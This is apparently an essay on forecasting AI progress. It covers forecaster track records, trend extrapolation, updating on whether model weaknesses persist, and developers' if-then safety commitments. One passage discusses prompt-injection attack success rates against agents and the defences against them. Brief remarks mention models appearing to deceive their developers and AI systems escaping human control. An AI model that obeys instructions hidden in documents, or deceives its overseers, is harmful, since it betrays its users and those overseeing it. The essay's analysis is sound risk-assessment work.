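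This happens with real models too. Hong found a 17-point gap on office work between two models that score about the same on Epoch's index. METR's latest tests show similar unevenness across a wider set of tasks, including some that need judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models kept improving at work that a program can check, but when they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

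To forecast one weakness, a researcher needs repeated measurements of it and a target. In Gray Swan's tests, a single prompt injection worked against Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of attempts. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts below 1%, that rate has to fall to about 0.01%, a change of 6.2 in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra and the model before it each gained about 3 in log-odds on ARC Prize's games, but progress against prompt injection is harder to extrapolate. The games stay the same from one model to the next, while attackers change their methods when a defence improves, so a falling success rate for last year's attacks is weak evidence about next year's.

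## Have forecasters expected too little of AI or too much?

Since 2021, several groups have collected dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with what happened. Most of the people they asked expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Earlier forecasters, and quite a few company leaders, expected more progress than occurred.

### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had recently released the MATH competition problems, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gave the first results.

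The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022. Google's Minerva, released on the day the forecast fell due, scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had thought likely. They slightly underestimated progress on a video benchmark. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tests classifiers on deliberately altered pictures. Classifiers' errors on such pictures have since proved unusually hard to fix.

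The forecasters' website limited how much uncertainty they could express, which made some of these misses look worse. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had been surprised that the original forecasters expected a score over 50% by 2025, and models reached that score three years early.

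Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score for June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below what Steinhardt had expected, and that the best MMLU score was slightly above. He had listed the ways developers might raise the scores and estimated how much each would add. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well.

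### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of them asked how well AI would do on particular tests, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

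| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' four misses may amount to only one or two separate mistakes, because one unexpected advance in training could raise every score. Multiplying their probabilities for the four outcomes gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, but that calculation wrongly treats the outcomes as independent.

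The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their misses on AI either. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also at least 30 times the actual amount.

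### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and his own with the outcomes. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less.

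The table combines his figures with medians from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming-contest problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
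| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

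The 32% for FrontierMath was Todd's personal forecast, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Experts expected models to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2030, but models passed that score soon after the survey closed.

The time-horizon question shows how forecasters can follow a trend and still be wrong. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. If horizons doubled every seven months, as they had on average since 2019, the record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was the experts' median forecast. If they doubled every four months, as they had more recently, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. METR published its 3.1-hour result before the survey closed.

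Todd's earlier forecasts were too low partly because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number about halfway between it and the slower one. He also hadn't fully appreciated how large a step it is from 2% to 4%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts then improved. He was judging his own forecasts, but he published numbers that others can check. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a similar miss. By early March, a January forecast of the 50% time horizon for the end of the year already looked clearly too low.

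### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by a contributor to FrontierMath, the general feeling when the benchmark came out in late 2024 was that it would stay hard for models for years and that they would not score above 5%. Models reached 10% to 25% within months.

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and the Riemann Hypothesis in November.

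LEAP's panelists answered a similar question with more recent evidence, shortly after AI had won gold at the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a survey of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts their upper quartile at 81% and their lower quartile at 30%. The event came about a year after the survey.

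These forecasts were poor, but not quite as poor as the gap between 2054 and 2026 suggests. Someone who gives a 50% chance over 30 years, spread evenly, gives about a 4% chance to the first 21 months. A 60% chance by 2040 implies about 6% for the first year. Todd gave 7% for the period to the end of 2027. Events with a 4% to 7% chance do happen, but luck is a less convincing explanation when the same forecasters also missed so many benchmark scores in the same direction.

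The 2054 figure also shouldn't carry much weight as a considered prediction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey team writes to every researcher it can reach who has published in leading AI venues. In 2023 about 15% of them, or 2,778 people, replied. The team treats the answers as rough estimates, and wording affects them a lot. For example, the median date in 2023 was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly equivalent.

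The gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea turned out to be smaller than Todd had expected. On October 6, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that its model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. Almost nobody had forecast results on that scale, but most of the 4,000 problems stayed open.

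### Forecasters who expected too much

In 1958 Allen Newell and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost 30 years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation.

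In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton based his advice about a whole profession on a forecast about reading scans, but radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for their findings.

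Company leaders have missed dates more recently. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades five prominent predictions and marks only the one about Olympiad gold correct. Besides Hinton's, the misses were three predictions about 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any person by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

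Five headline predictions are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a site that picks the boldest claims will find many failures. Some verdicts also depend on how strictly one reads the claim. Altman, for example, wasn't completely wrong, because Anthropic's coding agent was already earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. That adjustment works for several recent claims about capability, but Simon's forecast would still have been wrong.

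Ordinary forecasters sometimes expect too much too. One commentator cited in *2025 in AI predictions* expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was about 37%. Respondents to a survey for that year by the group AI Digest predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, but the best model got 81%.

That survey is also the best evidence that forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts were close to the results on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but too low on Cybench, a hacking test. Many respondents had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's reported 24% on FrontierMath was already above the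 median forecast that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher numbers.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The five writers considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later.

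In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. SWE-bench Verified scores were well behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 104% of the pace in the AI 2027 team's underlying model, but 66% of the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

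By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

METR then estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this estimate would put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

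AI progress has therefore moved from behind the scenario's schedule to ahead of it on the measure that matters most to the scenario's argument, though several other measures were still behind at the last full count. Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence about Anthropic, and the dates for the scenario's most dramatic events haven't arrived. Events so far support its account of 2025 and 2026 much better than its account of what comes next.

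Williams notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 also held up surprisingly well. One good forecast could be luck, because people remember the forecaster who got it right and forget the rest, but a second is better evidence because readers knew whose forecast to watch before they saw the results. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 in the 2025 survey, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected too much of AI.

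### Test scores, revenue and jobs

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores and company revenue. In the 2025 survey, their estimate of the leading companies' revenue was about half the actual figure. Unlike most forecasters, Todd may have overestimated revenue, with a forecast of $225 billion across the leading companies for the end of 2026.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little visible effect on total employment or economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right. This was an easier forecast, because large economies change slowly and a prediction of little change over a year or two is usually right whatever happens later.

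Forecasters can be right about one kind of question and wrong about the other. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of the American economy, and it comes from all over the world. Forecasters could have been wrong about it by a factor of two without the difference appearing in any national statistic. For the same reason, small effects on output so far don't show that AI's abilities have stalled, and forecasters' record of underestimating test scores doesn't show that large job losses are close.

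### Would extending the trend have worked better?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. The tournament's results are therefore weaker evidence about forecasts of AI benchmarks, which move quickly.

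Extending a trend also requires judgement about where to start it. In August 2025 the best FrontierMath score was about 25%. A straight line in log-odds from the 2% at launch, nine months before, would have reached about 98% by the end of 2026. A line from o3's 24% the previous December would have reached only about 27%. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, so the steeper line was much closer, but a forecaster could not have told from the three earlier scores which line to use.

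A new benchmark may have no trend to extrapolate. For MATH in 2021, a forecaster could instead have checked how fast scores rose on other benchmarks after their release. A reader of Steinhardt's first report cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Given that example, 50% on MATH would have seemed unlikely but not extraordinary.

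In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rough rule that can be used to estimate how long a trend will last. If we come across something at a random point in its life, and it has lasted *T* years so far, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*). METR's trend goes back about seven years, so it has a 78% chance of lasting two more years and a 41% chance of lasting ten more under this rule. The faster trend since early 2024 is nearly three years old, so its chances are about 60% and 23%.

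This rule ignores everything we know about what drives the trend, so it is only a starting point. By 2004, processor clock speeds had risen for about 33 years, which under the rule gives a 94% chance of two more, but they stalled that year because of heat. A trend can also speed up, as METR's did in 2024. A few steady years are enough to make the trend the default forecast for the next year or two, but not to support a forecast for 2040. Someone who expects the trend to stop suddenly within those two years should be able to name the cause.

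Good short-term forecasters aren't an obvious guide to the longer term either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

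## What should one ask about a newly found weakness?

Five questions help to judge whether a newly found weakness in an AI system will last.

1. Which model failed, when, and how hard did the testers try to make it succeed?
2. Do newer or larger models fail less often?
3. What causes the failure?
4. Is there a way to fix it, and will anyone pay for the work?
5. What result, by what date, would show that the weakness is lasting?

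### The model, the date and the effort

Bowman's rule for reporting failures, which is to identify the model and say whether the test was a trick, is meant for reviewers as well as authors. Reviewers already stop many authors from exaggerating what their systems can do. Bowman wants them to demand equally good evidence for claims about what systems can't do, even when those claims sound modest.

Bowman's rule leaves out elicitation, which means getting strong performances out of models. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop several AI companies' approach to dangerous capabilities, wants testers who are experienced at this and have enough time and money to do it.

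Even developers testing their own models can fall short of this. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

### The trend and the cause

A researcher can find out whether a weakness is shrinking by running the same test on older, newer, smaller and larger models. This often takes little work. Bowman points out that two successors to BERT worked with almost the same code, so researchers who studied only BERT could have tested the newer models with little or no extra programming. Bowman also recommends software that repeats old analyses on each new model, and tests written in advance for abilities that models don't have yet.

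Changing one thing at a time helps a tester find the cause. If a model gives wrong answers about a company's refund policy, the tester can paste the policy into the prompt and ask again. If 45 of 50 wrong answers become right, the model mostly lacked information, and a search tool will probably fix the problem. If only 5 do, the model is misreading the policy or reasoning badly about it, and a search tool won't help much.

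A known cause is evidence of a lasting limit only if later models will share that cause. Errors in counting letters had a well-understood cause, but models learned to work around it.

A good answer to the fourth question names a specific method, such as better data or a program that can check answers, and someone with a reason to use it. Saying that models always get better isn't enough. Whether anyone is working on a problem also affects how to interpret a lack of progress, as the next calculation shows.

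### Updating an estimate

If a researcher initially thinks a weakness has a 30% chance of lasting, one failure doesn't change that estimate, as the earlier example of the tester showed.

The researcher then waits for two new generations of models. A lasting weakness has a 0.9 probability of showing no progress over that time, and a temporary one has a 0.3 probability. If there is no progress, the chance that the weakness is lasting becomes

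(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 ÷ 0.48, or about 56%

All these figures are illustrative, including those in the table, which shows how the answer depends on what happened and whether anyone was trying.

| Over two generations | Probability if lasting | Probability if temporary | New chance that it is lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress, though developers tried | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% |
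| Clear progress | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6% |
| No progress, and hardly anyone tried | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |

With these numbers, progress is stronger evidence than a lack of progress. Two generations without progress raise the estimate by only 3 percentage points if hardly anyone tried to fix the weakness.

If another two generations passed without progress despite serious effort, the same calculation would raise the estimate from 56% to 79%. This treats the second wait as independent evidence, so 79% is too high if the same temporary obstacle, such as a shortage of data, held up all four generations.

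The starting figure is the hardest to justify. The nearest thing to a count in AI comes from Google's test of PaLM on 11 tasks where larger models had done worse. Performance kept falling on 4 of them. But the prize's organisers had chosen those tasks because of the bad trend, so 4 in 11 may be too high for weaknesses in general. A researcher who isn't sure of the starting figure can try several. Two generations without progress would raise a starting figure of 10% to 25%, and one of 50% to 75%.

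An estimate of 56% also leaves a 44% chance that the weakness is temporary. The results on ARC Prize's games would have justified a higher estimate in May 2026, yet that weakness was gone by September. A good estimate can be on the wrong side of 50%, so the decision whether to prepare shouldn't depend on it alone.

### When to prepare

It is worth preparing for an improvement if

chance of improvement × loss if unprepared > cost of preparing

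Dividing the cost by the loss gives the break-even chance, above which preparation pays.

Suppose a firm lets customers order money transfers by telephone. Voice-imitation software handles the local dialect badly, so the firm is safe from fake callers for now. If the software improved before the firm was ready, fraud would cost the firm $2 million. This figure is also invented.

| Preparation | Cost | Break-even chance |
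|---|---|---|
| Ring customers back before each transfer | $20,000 | 1% |
| Install a new payment system | $600,000 | 30% |
| Close the telephone service | $3 million | Never worth it |

The firm needs to know the chance that the software will improve before the firm could react, which is lower than the chance that the weakness is temporary. If the weakness has a 44% chance of being temporary, and half of temporary weaknesses disappear within the firm's planning period, this chance is 22%. The firm should therefore ring customers back but not install the new system. This assumes that each measure would prevent the whole loss. If a measure prevented only half, its break-even chance would double.

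A small chance is enough to justify preparing when preparation takes little effort compared with the possible loss. Bowman argues that even a small risk of a global catastrophe calls for a dramatic response. Dan Williams doubts that AI will soon far surpass people, but knows of no conclusive argument against it and thinks the possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

A small risk does not justify a response that is itself very expensive or harmful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives the example of controls on nuclear weapons, which have required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because making a bomb requires enriched uranium, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights.

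The rule also gives no clear answer when nobody knows how likely the loss is. If a measure costs $50 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it is worthwhile only if the loss has at least a 5% chance of happening. If informed people's estimates of that chance run from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation can't settle their disagreement. They may still agree on cheaper steps, such as better measurement or security that helps against many threats.

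### If-then commitments

People who disagree about when a weakness will disappear can still agree on what to do when it does. Karnofsky calls such an agreement an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are.

Karnofsky's main example is the ability to advise someone without specialist training well enough that they have a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model had this ability, its developer would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get the advice and that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the model's weights. People who expect the ability soon would get protections soon, while people who think it will never arrive would have to accept little more than testing for it.

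Testers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they mostly use easier tasks, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on these probably can't give expert help, but one that does well may still be unable to. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin by starting the protections when tests suggest that the ability is near.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes such a margin. The company sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes this "safety buffer" too small, the company may test more often or change the thresholds.

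A margin that looks large can run out within months. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective computation, which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in efficiency. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective computation grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, or about five if progress were twice as fast.

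### How the commitments have worked

If-then commitments depend on people being able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) found this much harder than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end. Anthropic turned on stricter protections in May 2025 as a precaution. That worked for protections it had the means to adopt, but the uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

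In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, described another problem. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause development. This put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think their decisions were unreasonable. A company's report that its model lacks an ability is therefore less convincing when finding that ability would have seriously hurt the company.

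In February 2026, Anthropic stopped presenting these pauses as something it would do alone. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow unilaterally. Karnofsky defends the change, arguing that targets work best when ambitious but achievable. The old policy did push Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons.

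In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund credit the company with being honest about its constraints but worry that other companies will use the change to weaken their own promises.

Other developers' frameworks have drawn similar criticism. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* promises not to release a model that crosses a threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this commits OpenAI to little, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version of DeepMind's framework an improvement, but says it still depends on the company's own judgement,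 with little outside accountability.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists warning signs that people might have chosen in 2020 as reasons to pause AI development, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers. It argues that models have since shown or nearly shown all of them, yet development has not paused. Nobody had agreed to those thresholds in 2020, and it is easy to pick thresholds afterwards that models have already crossed. Still, the argument shows why it helps to write thresholds down early, before people get used to each new ability.

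The frameworks sometimes affect what companies do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed its work and paused some training for two weeks, partly because its Astra model seemed close to a cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model did reach that threshold. These actions are better evidence than a promise, though a company can change a threshold it set itself.

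### Adaptation buffers

Thresholds at the leading companies can't keep an ability rare for long. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once someone reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a powerful gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner calls the time between these two points an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences, for example by helping power companies improve their security or by stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that such measures should accompany limits on the models.

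Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting to release the weights of their most capable models, which delays its end, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. Toner opposes trying to stop the spread permanently, because the controls would have to become more and more intrusive as the necessary computing got cheaper.

The length of the buffer determines whether people have time to prepare after a weakness has gone. Suppose free models match the leading ones after 12 months, and hospitals need 18 months to replace insecure software. The hospitals have to start six months before any model has the dangerous ability, while the best models are still failing the tests. A bank that can change its telephone procedures in a week can safely wait for the leading models to improve.

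Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. A new technique could also improve models that people have already downloaded, leaving almost no warning. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Hidden instructions in documents

The most detailed figures on prompt injection come from Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which are now a year old, so someone should repeat them on the latest models. The tests are realistic because the testers tried to trick the model, as real attackers do. For other weaknesses, a failure produced by trickery would normally be less informative about everyday use.

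Defenses have improved against known attacks but not against attackers who adapt. The cause will persist in later models unless developers find a reliable way to separate a user's request from the text of a document. Companies that sell agents have a strong reason to pay for a fix and have been trying since 2023, so the lack of a solution justifies the larger update. Applying that update twice would raise a starting estimate of 30% that the weakness will last to the 79% calculated earlier.

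The end of 2028 would be a fair deadline for judging whether the weakness lasts. Suppose attackers know the defences, can make 100 attempts, and target an agent that can still do ordinary work. If they succeed less than 1% of the time by that date, the weakness wasn't lasting. If they still succeed more than 10% of the time, people should plan around it indefinitely.

Until then, a firm should restrict what its agents can do. The plan-first agent described earlier completed 7 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected one. For a firm that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a month and earns $5 from each completed task, the protection costs about $350 a month in lost work. If one successful attack would cost $50,000, the protection pays for itself if it prevents an attack that would otherwise have more than a 0.7% chance of succeeding each month.

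### Choosing the key findings

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the best models then available were poor at picking out the main findings of research. Nobody had designed the tasks to trick them. But the tasks came from one organisation, and better elicitation, such as having a second model criticise the first one's choices, might help.

Epoch's averages combine many skills, so there is no useful trend yet. The cause of the weakness is also uncertain. To investigate it, a tester could give a model ten results from a study, including the important ones, and ask it to rank them by importance. If it ranked them well, its problem would be noticing important results in the data; otherwise, it would be judging importance.

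Developers could train models on the choices of experienced researchers, and they have reason to pay for this because it would speed up their own work. But such choices are hard to check. With so little history, the initial estimate should change only slightly.

A suitable test would have several experts each pick the most important finding in each of 100 unpublished studies, and have models do the same. It would be good evidence of a lasting weakness if, at the end of 2028, the best model still agreed with the experts much less often than they agreed with one another, despite serious efforts to train it. For now, a laboratory should have a person choose what to report. A government that expects this weakness to slow the automation of AI research should pay for regular measurements, since these are cheap and developers are likely to be working on a fix.

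### "It will be fixed" can never be refuted

Sceptics object that believers in progress can always say a weakness will disappear later. The objection is fair when the believer gives no date, because "it will be fixed eventually" fits any result. Such a claim shouldn't count as a forecast or affect anyone's plans.

A date and a test make it possible to show that the claim is wrong, as Ford's was when it had no driverless taxi by 2021. Someone who believes a weakness will fade can still pick a later date, but should then be less confident that it will. Suppose they give an 80% chance that the weakness will be gone by the end of 2028, a 10% chance that it will go later, and a 10% chance that it never will. If it is still there in 2029, only the last two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely, so the chance they give to its never going away should rise from 10% to 50%.

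Several forecasts together give a stronger test than one. If someone gives each of ten unrelated weaknesses an 80% chance of disappearing by a certain date, and only four do, the forecasts were almost certainly too confident, because accurate forecasts would produce a result that bad less than 1% of the time. Sceptics can take the same test by giving their own probabilities for those weaknesses and dates.
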